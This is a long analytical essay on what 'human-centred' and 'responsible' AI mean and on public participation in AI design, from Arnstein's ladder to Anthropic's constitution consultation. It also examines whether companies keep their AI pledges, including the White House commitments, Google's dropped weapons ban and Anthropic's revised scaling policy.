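Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, argues that all AI is necessarily human-centred. She defines AI as any relationship in which an artefact appears to perform human cognitive labour, which includes the abacus and the alarm clock. Humans are always involved, whether as users, sources of data, or unseen, low-paid workers who label and correct the output. Guest judges a technology by how it affects human skills. It can replace human labour without harm, enhance it, or displace it and leave people less skilled. For example, a calculator does not harm an adult who can already add, but a child who relies on one may never learn to.

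If everything from an abacus to a chatbot is human-centred, the phrase doesn't help anyone decide which product to trust. Guest reaches this conclusion partly by using "centred" to mean that humans are indispensable, whereas IBM and the EU mean that AI should be good for people. This difference supports her argument, because the workers in a garment factory, another of her examples, are indispensable to it and may still be badly treated.

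Her three categories also help outsiders check companies' claims. A company that promises to "augment" its customers' staff should be able to show what the staff can still do without the product. She applies the categories less convincingly to current AI. She classes language models, image generators and companion chatbots as harmful displacement in every case, although her own calculator example suggests that the effect depends on who uses the tool and what they already know. For example, an experienced lawyer who checks a model's draft is in a different position from a student who hands one in.

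### Serving users, keeping control and having a say

Much of the confusion comes from the word "centred", which has at least three meanings in this literature. A system can meet any one of them without meeting the others. The word can mean that a system serves its users well, as in the ISO standard. It can mean that a human stays in control of the system, as Shneiderman and Xu require. Or it can mean that the people the system affects have a say in it, as Mihalcea and colleagues recommend.

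In an invented example, a city buys software to screen housing benefit claims. The software scores each claim for fraud risk and automatically suspends payment on those with the highest scores. The vendor followed the ISO method carefully. It watched caseworkers at their desks, tested three designs with them and halved the time they spend on paperwork. The caseworkers like the software, and the city can truthfully call it human-centred AI in the first sense. Yet no caseworker can stop a suspension, and claimants find out from a letter that their rent money has not arrived.

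After complaints, the city changes the software so that a caseworker must confirm each suspension. Formally, a human now makes the final decision, but the claimants still have no part in the process. If each caseworker receives 200 flagged claims in a working day of seven and a half hours, she has two minutes and fifteen seconds for each, and she will probably confirm nearly all of them. To know whether she is in control, an outsider would need to see how often she overrules the software and what happens to her when she does.

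Another city gives a panel of claimants, the people its system affects, the right to approve or reject the scoring criteria before anyone uses them. This gives them more power than most of what is called participation. But the software is slow and confusing, and the caseworkers who use it hate it. Once the panel has approved the criteria, the software suspends payments automatically, with no human controlling the individual decision.

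A resident who reads that either city uses "human-centred AI" will probably assume that a person looks at her claim. She would be wrong about the second city, and about the first before its reform. Yet neither city has said anything clearly false, because the term has several meanings and each city can choose one that its software satisfies.

A city that is human-centred in all three senses is not necessarily accountable. Its software could be pleasant to use, its caseworkers could have time to think, and the claimants' panel could have approved the criteria, yet 500 families could still lose their rent money by mistake. Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires somebody to whom the city must answer for the mistake, and none of the three meanings includes this requirement. The first city, with its reformed software, would inform residents better if it replaced "human-centred" with a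 statement that the vendor tested the designs with caseworkers, that a caseworker must confirm every suspension, and that claimants had no part in choosing the criteria. It should also say who, if anyone, can order the software switched off.

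## Public participation, from consultation to a veto

The second city in the last example gave benefit claimants the power to reject its scoring criteria, which organisations rarely do. When a company or government department says the public helped shape its AI, it usually means it asked some people for their opinions and then made the decisions itself. City planners were arguing about the difference between consulting people and giving them power long before anyone applied it to AI.

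### Arnstein's ladder and the four modes

In the 1960s, US federal programmes for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods required officials to involve the residents. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on one of these programmes, thought much of this involvement was for show. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she ranked it on eight rungs by how much power residents had. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to educate or "cure" residents instead of letting them take part. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, residents may hear about the plans and comment on them, but nobody has to act on what they say. Arnstein called this tokenism. Only the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) give residents a share in the decision. She counted a citizens' veto as a form of delegated power.

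If the company that sells hiring software held monthly workshops with job applicants, it would reach only the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder, however many applicants came. Most AI projects seem to stop at about the same level. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Corbett and colleagues that placed recent academic projects on the ladder and found that most informed or consulted people.

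*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) condenses Arnstein's idea and several other traditions into four modes of participation. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Mode | What participants do | At the hiring company |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State their preferences | Applicants fill in a survey about what the software should reward |
| Include | Discuss options that somebody else drew up | Applicants debate three sets of criteria that the product team wrote |
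| Collaborate | Help to create the options | Applicants draft criteria with the product team, and managers choose |
| Own | Shape the process and decide the outcome | Applicants decide how to set the criteria, then set them |

Delgado and colleagues do not think every project should aim for ownership. For instance, employers have a legitimate interest in whom they hire, so it would be odd to let applicants alone decide what hiring software rewards.

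A veto has no obvious place in the table, because the modes mostly differ in how much people contribute to a design. A panel of applicants could have the right to refuse a system they had no part in designing. Applicants could also spend a year drafting criteria with the product team and have no way to stop managers from dropping those criteria.

### What participants get to decide

To find out how researchers involve people in practice, Delgado and colleagues collected 80 papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, in fields such as education, healthcare and public services. They also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors.

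All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, such as how the system explains its outputs. Only 8 let them help shape the system's scope and purpose, and only 8 let them influence the model itself, for example by choosing what data it uses or how high a score must be to trigger a decision. None let them rule out AI. In 74 projects, the project leads chose who took part. Sixty-eight projects used surveys, interviews or similar methods to elicit people's preferences or values, and 57 of those did so only once.

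The zero is weaker evidence than the other figures, because Delgado and colleagues searched for papers that described the design of an AI system and would probably have missed a project that was abandoned after residents rejected it. In nine in ten of these self-described participatory projects, the team had decided what the system was for before anyone else had a say.

The interviewees mostly blamed a lack of time and money, and priorities set from above. One academic who worked on social welfare described researchers talking "to a bunch of people" without really empowering them, and added, "we call it 'human-centered design'". An interviewee from industry said that participation often meant two hours of someone's time, and that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, arguing that token participation can be worse than none if it exploits the participants or replaces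 something more meaningful.

Some projects used stand-ins for the people they meant to involve. Teachers played the part of children, and actors trained to portray patients helped design a health-counselling chatbot. Other teams trained a model on people's stated preferences and used it to vote on their behalf. One interviewee, who was building a system to allocate resources, found that many participants' priorities changed greatly during the exercise. They first thought about their own access to the resources and later considered factors such as poverty, a change the project would have missed if it had asked them only once at the start.

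Most of these projects came from research, not from companies selling products. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared commercial practice with official advice in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and Amnesty International, and found that 26 of the organisations recommended involving people to rebalance decision-making power. They also surveyed 130 people who work on AI. Only 11% said they involved outsiders to give agency to the people their system affects, while 58% did so to understand people's needs and 48% to make the product easier to use.

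The survey also asked about one system that each respondent had worked on. Of the respondents, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public in developing it. For affected people who don't use the system, such as applicants ranked by hiring software, the figures were 32% and 11%. Kallina and colleagues tested whether teams were more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. The test had little power to detect one, since only about five of the 130 respondents had involved the public.

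Kallina and colleagues also interviewed ten of the respondents. None reported working out a system's objectives with its users or the people it affects, and nearly all said that management or a client's management had imposed the objectives. Three used outside opinion to check whether an objective was worth pursuing. One interviewee described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The sample is small and most survey respondents came from a paid online panel, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. However, the interviewees volunteered to say more about the subject and probably cared about it more than most of their colleagues.

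More recent research gives little sign of rapid change. *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026) reviewed 26 papers, selected from 202, that were published between 2019 and mid-2025 and linked participatory AI to social justice. Only four reported what Lupetti and colleagues considered a truly symmetrical partnership between researchers and a community. One of the four concerned smart streetlights in San Diego, where researchers sat on the steering committees of a local coalition and its members contributed to the research. Eighteen of the 26 papers focused on the stage at which a project defines its problem, when outsiders could have the most influence. This higher share is not comparable with the figure of 8 in 80, because many of the 26 papers only argue for participation or propose a framework for it.

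### Participation-washing

Critics accuse an organisation of participation-washing when it presents consultation or unpaid labour as giving people power over a system. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) warn machine-learning researchers against this practice in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They cite international development, where powerful agencies have manufactured the consent of the communities they claim to help.

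Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work is by far the most common. Web users who pick out photographs of traffic lights to prove they are human help train image-recognition models, usually without knowing it. Google has sent contractors into the streets to photograph the faces of people from minority groups, who signed a consent form and received small rewards. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, let people opt out and pay those who take part. They argue that consultation must suit its context and that participation as justice requires a long-term partnership.

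Calling all this unpaid work participation-washing stretches the term. Nobody tells a person clicking on traffic lights that she is helping to govern AI, so the company has made no false claim about her role. It would become participation-washing if the company counted her among the "millions of people who shape our AI". The remedies also differ, because paying her would be fairer but would not give her any say over the model.

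Consultation is easier to misrepresent because it looks more like power. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) quotes a warning from Abeba Birhane and her co-authors that companies can use the results of participation for their own benefit while the communities involved gain little. Birhane and her co-authors compare this to colonial rulers who made their rule look legitimate by taking over local structures of authority. *From inclusion to illusion* (Corsi, Melis and colleagues) suggests that participation in digital projects can be ethics-washing, because companies may invite the public in to make their products look more ethical.

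A consultation is not ethics-washing if the organisation describes it accurately. For example, an organisation might survey 200 applicants and then choose the criteria itself. If it says so, applicants can judge how limited their role was. Saying "We built this with applicants" on the basis of that survey alone would be misleading.

### A company asks the public for rules

A post on the OECD's AI policy site says that every major AI lab now runs some form of public consultation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, ran an early one in 2023 with a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project. Claude's training relied partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that Anthropic's staff had written. A language model judges possible answers against the principles, and its judgements guide further training. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that a small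 number of developers mostly set the values of AI models, and presents the consultation as an experiment in giving the public a say.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes each step. Five of its seven authors worked at Anthropic, but they are unusually open about the choices they made.

1. **Choosing the participants.** A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. It could not match them by race. The researchers screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it, because such people had given poor data in a trial run.
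2. **Asking the question.** The invitation, which Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces, was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants voted on statements using an online platform called Polis and could add their own after voting on 30. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, and drew seven of those directly from Anthropic's existing constitution.
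3. **Moderating.** Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and those they considered irrelevant, which left 275. One that they removed was "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no means of doing so.
4. **Selecting.** Participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The platform sorted them into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers ranked each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other.
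5. **Training.** The researchers turned the highest-ranked statements into a constitution and trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own.

The multiplication in the fourth step rewards agreement between the groups. A statement supported by 80% of each group scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while one supported by everybody in one group and 60% of the other scores 0.60. The researchers set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. This made the training more likely to work and the two models easier to compare. A statement needed a score of about 0.723, equivalent to roughly 85% support in each group.

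This protects a minority from rules it strongly opposes, but it also removes most of the rules people disagree about, which are the ones where it matters most who decides. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) similarly criticises such exercises for seeking consensus and leaving little room for conflicting views.

Huang and colleagues think their 21 opening statements probably made no material difference, since participants eventually had 275 to vote on. This is plausible for the vote counts. But they also report that people in trial runs without examples were often confused and proposed statements outside the scope of the exercise. The examples therefore influenced what people thought they could ask for, as they were presumably meant to.

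The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than the other model on a test covering nine social categories, and did equally well at language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused to answer. These results suggest public input need not make a model worse. They are weaker evidence that participation itself helps, because a company could have written the same principles without asking anyone.

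The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. According to Peter and Devlin, the company adopted only one of the publicly chosen principles in its later models, even though it acknowledged that the two constitutions had little in common. Participants could not insist on the others or reject the finished constitution, and they never got to vote on whether to build the chatbot. It is unclear whether Anthropic has repeated the exercise. A single round in 2023 would be weak evidence of what people want from the models of 2026, which can do far more.

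Judging by what Anthropic said about this exercise, it seems unfair to call it participation-washing. Anthropic described it as an experiment, trained a model as it had told participants it would, and published the voting data so that others could criticise the method. But someone who accepted an invitation to "pick rules for our AI Chatbot" could reasonably have expected the rules to end up in the chatbot that Anthropic sells. The exercise would become participation-washing if the company cited it as evidence that the public governs Claude.

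Elmqvist and colleagues argue that no community-based process can realistically overcome the barriers of money and scale to training foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. They put their hopes in the smaller systems that people build on top of these models. Anthropic's exercise concerned only fine-tuning, a later and cheaper stage of training, but scale was not the obstacle there. A thousand people and a web page were enough to produce a working alternative, and Anthropic then chose how much of it to use.

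A slower process can give participants more influence over the questions. For *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) spent two years with 30 community organisations in Montréal, developing a dataset to retrain a model that generates images of public spaces. The organisations came up with 634 concepts, which Mushkani condensed into six criteria for judging the images. Residents then compared images from the retrained and original models. They preferred the retrained model in 700 judgements and the original in 300, and were neutral in the other 1,100, so retraining brought a clear improvement in only a third of the comparisons. Mushkani treats the neutral answers as a finding that a city should discuss rather than as noise to remove through training.

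### Is participation worth its cost?

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), which Maas and Moreno Inglés summarise, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disputes many critics' assumption that more participation would be better. He argues that participation needs a justification because it takes time and money, and can lead to worse decisions if the participants know less than the experts they replace. He considers three possible justifications: coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives, and a shared system of cooperation. In his view, AI provides none of them. It coerces people only where somebody was already coercing them, as in courts and government. Its pervasive effects come from the society around it, and it does not draw people into any new system of cooperation. Himmelreich still wants democratic control of AI, but through deliberation and better democratic institutions.

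Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that the costs are high and that not everyone should take part in everything. They prefer groups that represent the people affected. But they reject the claim that AI doesn't coerce. They argue that hospitals, banks and courts now rely on it so heavily that people in modern societies cannot opt out. They also deny that anyone can separate the effects of AI from those of society, because developers build values into a system when they decide, for example, what counts as fair.

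The first reply would apply equally to electricity and accounting software, which people can't opt out of either, yet few would conclude that the public should help design them. The second is better, but it shows only that developers make choices with social consequences. Participation may not be the best way to control those choices, since a legislature could also ban certain criteria.

Maas and Moreno Inglés make a more persuasive argument about arbitrary power. They compare developers to a benevolent dictator, who may treat people well but could stop at any time. If a company can decide whom to invite, which suggestions to keep and when to end the process, the participants depend on its goodwill even when it listens to them. Anthropic's exercise fits this description, because the company was free to adopt 95 ideas or one. Himmelreich could agree that such power needs a check and still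 prefer a court or regulator to provide it. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because Maas and Moreno Inglés also conclude that voluntary participation achieves little and that the law must intervene.

They call what is missing "participation teeth". The law would require developers to include an independent person or body trained in involving the public, who would suggest whom to invite and check that the developers took participants' views into account. Developers would have to disclose what participants told them and what they did about it, and participants could contest the result.

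Current European law is much weaker. The passages of the EU's AI Act that Maas and Moreno Inglés quote say that developers should involve outsiders "when relevant" and that organisations using high-risk systems "could" do so. The OECD post says the Act requires stakeholder involvement, but both passages come from the recitals, which are not binding.

Maas and Moreno Inglés write that avoiding participation-washing would require, among other things, that people can refuse the development of a system. But their legal proposal gives participants only the right to contest how developers used their input, and it does not specify who would settle the dispute or whether the system could go ahead in the meantime.

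### What a working veto needs

Participatory design began among people who already had some power to refuse. Elmqvist and colleagues trace it to projects that researchers ran with Scandinavian trade unions in the late 1970s, when workers feared that computers would replace them or make their skills worthless. The workers had strong unions and legal protection, so employers had reasons to listen however good or bad the workshops were. American screenwriters had similar leverage when they won limits on the use of AI in their 2023 contract. Job applicants and benefit claimants can't go on strike, so they would need a law or a binding agreement to give them a veto.

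A veto also partly answers the objection that participation takes too much of people's time. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees imagined full participation as people coming to the office and making every decision, with no time left for their own lives. Refusing a system takes far less time than designing one. In the city that screens benefit claims, a panel of claimants could spend two days a year on the test results and the scoring criteria. A refusal would mostly set back the city, which could lose a year's work, so officials would have a reason to consult claimants properly beforehand. Offering a veto is also some evidence that an organisation expects its system to pass inspection, because an organisation that expects failure has more to lose by offering one.

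The city could easily create a panel that only appears to have a veto. It could appoint friendly members, show them a demonstration instead of the error rates, and ask for their approval a week before launch, after it had paid the vendor. If they agreed, the city could truthfully announce that claimants had approved the system. It could also reserve the right to overrule the panel in "exceptional circumstances" or abolish it after its first refusal.

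For the veto to work, someone other than the city has to choose the members, perhaps by lot or through claimants' organisations. The members need access to the evidence and to independent advice, and the rules must prevent officials from going ahead after a refusal. Sharvari Bondre, writing for an institute at the Technical University of Munich, notes that refusal becomes possible when participation begins with defining the problem rather than refining a solution. A claimant who joins at that stage can ask why the city wants to score people for fraud at all.

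Twelve claimants do not speak for all claimants, and they may veto a system because it would treat a few of them worse, even if it would pay most people faster. The panel should therefore publish its reasons, and the city should be able to submit a revised proposal. A veto is also a poor way to improve a system, since it can only stop what others have designed. The panel that approves the scoring criteria in March has no power over a mistaken suspension in June unless its rights continue after launch.

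## "Responsible AI" principles and pledges, and whether companies keep them

Benefit claimants and job applicants who can't refuse an AI system have to rely on the promises of the people behind it. Companies usually present these promises as a list of "responsible AI" principles. Some also make pledges, which are public promises of specific conduct that no law requires. The company generally judges for itself whether it has kept either kind of promise, and it can often change the text later.

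### Who is responsible, for what and to whom

"Responsible" can mean careful, as in a responsible driver, or accountable, as in the driver responsible for a crash. "Responsible AI" suggests both, but its definitions tend to cover only care. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, calls the term contentious and defines it as what people do to design, develop, deploy and govern AI in line with fundamental values, so that it benefits people and the environment with as little risk as possible. A company could meet this definition without anyone having to answer for its mistakes.

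Guiao argues in *Why ‘responsible AI’ has a fundamental flaw* that the term shifts accountability and liability from specific actors to principles that are hard to enforce. The responsible party could be a system's developer, deployer or user, or any of the intermediaries. Guiao wrote during an Australian government consultation on "safe and responsible AI", and quotes the New South Wales Ombudsman's warning to the consultation that the phrase could distract people from asking who is responsible, to whom, for what and by which rules. Walther (2026) makes a similar complaint about "AI ethics" in *Why ‘AI Ethics’ Is a Misnomer*.

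Suppose hiring software rejects an applicant because illness left a gap in her CV. The vendor says the employer chose the criteria, the employer says it bought a responsible product, and the recruiter says she followed the ranking. All of them may have endorsed the same principles. Guiao gives no example of a company that escaped liability because of the label, and a slogan doesn't change whom the law holds liable. But the applicant has to know whom to complain to before the law can help her, and she can't learn that from the label.

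Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, object to a related phrase, "responsible use". They describe six habits of people who acknowledge the harms of AI but defend careful use of it. These people take criticism of the technology as an attack on themselves, and treat a real need as proof that a product meets it. They accuse critics of hypocrisy for flying or eating meat, and complain that firm criticism puts others off. They credit today's products with scientific results from quite different technology. They also trust their own care to protect them, and Bender and Muldowney ask how they could know that it does.

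Talk of responsible use can shift attention from the company selling a product to the conscience of the person using it. If the hiring company trains recruiters in "responsible use", a bad rejection starts to look like the recruiter's fault. However, people can defend a sound position with bad arguments, so the six habits don't show that careful use is impossible. Bender and Muldowney also advise people to ask what need a tool meets, what evidence there is that it works and whether the result justifies the ethical harm. They accept, for instance, software that turns scanned pages into text. Many defenders of responsible use would say they have these same questions in mind. The main remaining dispute is whether the conduct of the large AI companies should count against any use of their products.

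### Agreement on words

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compares 84 documents on AI principles from companies, governments and other bodies. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84, but the overlap was large enough to look like a consensus.

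The documents differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. Although "responsible AI" was a common phrase, the documents rarely defined responsibility. Some assigned it to developers or designers, others to institutions or the whole industry. They also disagreed about whether an AI system could itself be accountable. This is better evidence for Guiao's worry than anything in Guiao's own article.

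Two organisations can sign the same principle of fairness and act very differently, and each may think the other is breaking it. Suppose hiring software scores 100 applicants under fifty and 100 over fifty, and 30 of the younger group and 15 of the older group score above 70. One employer interviews everyone above 70, because it thinks the same score should earn the same treatment. Another thinks the scores undervalue older applicants, so it lowers the bar for them until it interviews 30 from each group.

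Businesses had gaps between their ethics policies and their practice long before AI. Ruster cites a study by Weaver, Treviño and Cochran of the 1,000 largest US firms as of 1994. Most had adopted ethics policies and codes, which cost little, but firms varied widely in how far they put them into practice. A study of large global firms in 2024 similarly found that they tended to over-engineer their responsible AI principles and that few had put them extensively into practice.

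### Why a principle may not bind anyone

Some principles are so abstract that a critic would struggle to show a company had broken them. The first of Google's 2018 AI principles was "Be socially beneficial," and almost any product that people choose to buy benefits somebody. In their 2023 commitments to the White House, AI companies "commit generally" to advancing privacy, and a single new privacy setting might satisfy that.

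A promise that looks specific can also have conditions that let a company do little or nothing to keep it. Google promised "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal", but Google itself decided what was appropriate. The White House commitments include working with other companies "as appropriate" on ways to identify AI-generated audio and images. More significantly, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful overall than the best in the industry at the time. A company could have signed it and then released several slightly weaker models, and the commitments would not have applied to any of them. When more companies signed that September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

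A promise may also have no owner. Google headed its promise of feedback and appeal "Be accountable to people", but did not identify the people, or the employee who would hear an appeal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in which the company sets out how it manages catastrophic risks from its models, is better in this respect. It makes one member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying out the policy, and that person's duties include approving decisions to develop or release models. (Whether such people have real power is a matter for "Ethics boards and responsible-AI teams".)

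Finally, the company that wrote a promise can usually revise it alone. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company, and nobody else has to agree. The July 2026 edition of the policy lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

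The hiring company could avoid most of these defects with a promise like this:

> Before each release, our head of testing compares how often the software rejects applicants over and under fifty. If one group's rejection rate is more than a quarter higher than the other's, she stops the release. We publish every result, and we will give six months' notice before we weaken this promise.

The company could still break or weaken the promise. But applicants would know what counted as a breach and who was supposed to prevent it, and they would have six months to object to a change. The section "When a misleading ethical claim breaks the law" covers what a court could do about a breach.

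### A code of ethics in an experiment

A clear principle has no effect if staff ignore it when making decisions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and intends it as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code serves that purpose.

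McNamara and colleagues asked 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. Roughly half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code of ethics, and saw a short version of the code. Participants then considered 11 dilemmas, which the researchers took mostly from developers' posts on an online forum and from an earlier experiment. For each dilemma, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

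The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions for either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's pollution only during official tests. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would build the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

The experiment can't rule out a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more on any one dilemma. The comparison group also read that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment tested what a code adds to that message. It measured what people said they would do about an invented case, without a manager or a deadline. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that codes reduced unethical choices,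 while others found no effect.

Knowing about the real scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned it would build the cheating software, and those who did not mention it were significantly more willing to (*p* = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from seeing how their own decisions resemble notorious ones. That is plausible, but they did not randomly assign students to know about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

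The experiment also did not measure whether a code, like a publicly stated aspiration, gives engineers something to quote when they want to refuse an order.

### Checking the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* provides more direct evidence about companies, because the researchers checked specific promises, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Seven companies made the eight commitments in July 2023, eight more companies did so that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations.

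Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%). The whole team settled the rest. Ambiguous wording in the commitments was a main cause of disagreement, so even people who had studied the text closely could not always tell whether a company had complied.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The scores varied much more between promises than between most of the companies:

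| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses for which its models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test its models for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
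| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described what its models can do, which also helps to market them. Only Google and Inflection published evidence that their trust and safety teams had real resources or authority. The average score for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

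A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without saying so. That is quite likely for security, where publishing details could help an attacker. The scoring was generous in other respects. Companies that don't produce audio or images still passed the four indicators on labelling AI-generated audio and images. Without those, the average falls from 53% to about 47%. Meta also received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

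The scores don't show whether the commitments changed anything. The companies that signed first averaged 69% and those that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the promises simply suited the first group's existing business better. To measure an effect, someone would need to know what each company was doing before it signed, which the White House did not ask. The researchers recommend that companies report on each promise, perhaps six months after making it. (A second White House accord, from 2026, provides for outside auditors, which "Audits, certificates and transparency scores" covers.)

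### OpenAI's vocabulary

OpenAI, which had the highest score, rarely uses the word "ethics". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* searched 424 articles published on the company's website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. In 2024, the busiest year, the articles mentioned ethics 7 times, risk 386 times and safety 687 times. The article that used "ethics" most was about a new compliance chief whose previous job title, at Uber, included the word. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven used the word "ethics" in the text. The word was more common in academic publications, appearing in 31 of 180.

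The researchers conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), which left less room for questions of justice and for the people its products affect. Their word counts are consistent with that. They also say they identified significant ethics-washing, but word counts alone can't establish this. Someone would have to check whether OpenAI's tests and releases match its talk of safety.

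The counts can also be misleading. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly because engineers use the word for the rule by which a program chooses its next action. The yearly totals partly depend on how much OpenAI published.

### Google's list of things it would not build

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage. That June, Google published its AI principles and listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", and technology whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Google also said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

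The list was far more specific than "Be socially beneficial", but people could still dispute what it covered. It included weapons and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. That description would not normally fit general computing services for an army. When Google won a share of a cloud contract with the Israeli government in 2021, some employees thought it was abandoning its principles. Google replied that the contract was not for military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

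In February 2025, Google replaced the principles and dropped the list. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people and that countries were competing to lead in it. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share their values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other things. They did not explain why Google dropped the ban on weapons in particular. In the new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and alignment with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

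Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. Someone can sincerely believe, as Google argued, that a democracy needs the best available technology to defend itself, but that would support a narrower exception, such as allowing defensive work for democratic governments while keeping the limit on surveillance. Google instead removed the part of its principles that outsiders could most easily check, and kept describing its approach as responsible.

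### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". This implied that it would pause training or release if its safeguards were inadequate.

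Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always included an exception to its commitments. Williams and Freund trace how the exception grew in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. At first, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on course to cause a global catastrophe. In a footnote, the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

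Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, since each company's safety depends on what the others do. It argued that if one developer stopped and the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund report a second reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause or very costly safeguards.

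Anthropic still commits to delaying development and release in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could greatly accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its catastrophic risks are under control. In the second situation, Anthropic will delay until it matches those competitors' safeguards.

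A close race with one careless competitor falls into neither category, though this is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic has therefore retained the promise mainly for situations where it would lose relatively little by pausing. By the logic of costly signals, outsiders can learn less from this promise than they seemingly could from the old one, because a less careful company could make it too. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the evidence is clear or strong enough.

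Anthropic replaced the old pledge with a promise to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". An outside body must review a report only if the report covers a model above a very high capability threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

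Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the revision but came to see it more favourably. They think the old pledge made it more embarrassing to release a dangerous model, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty about that to a promise it would not keep. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and Williams and Freund consider the risk reports a real gain in transparency, although the company largely assesses its own work.

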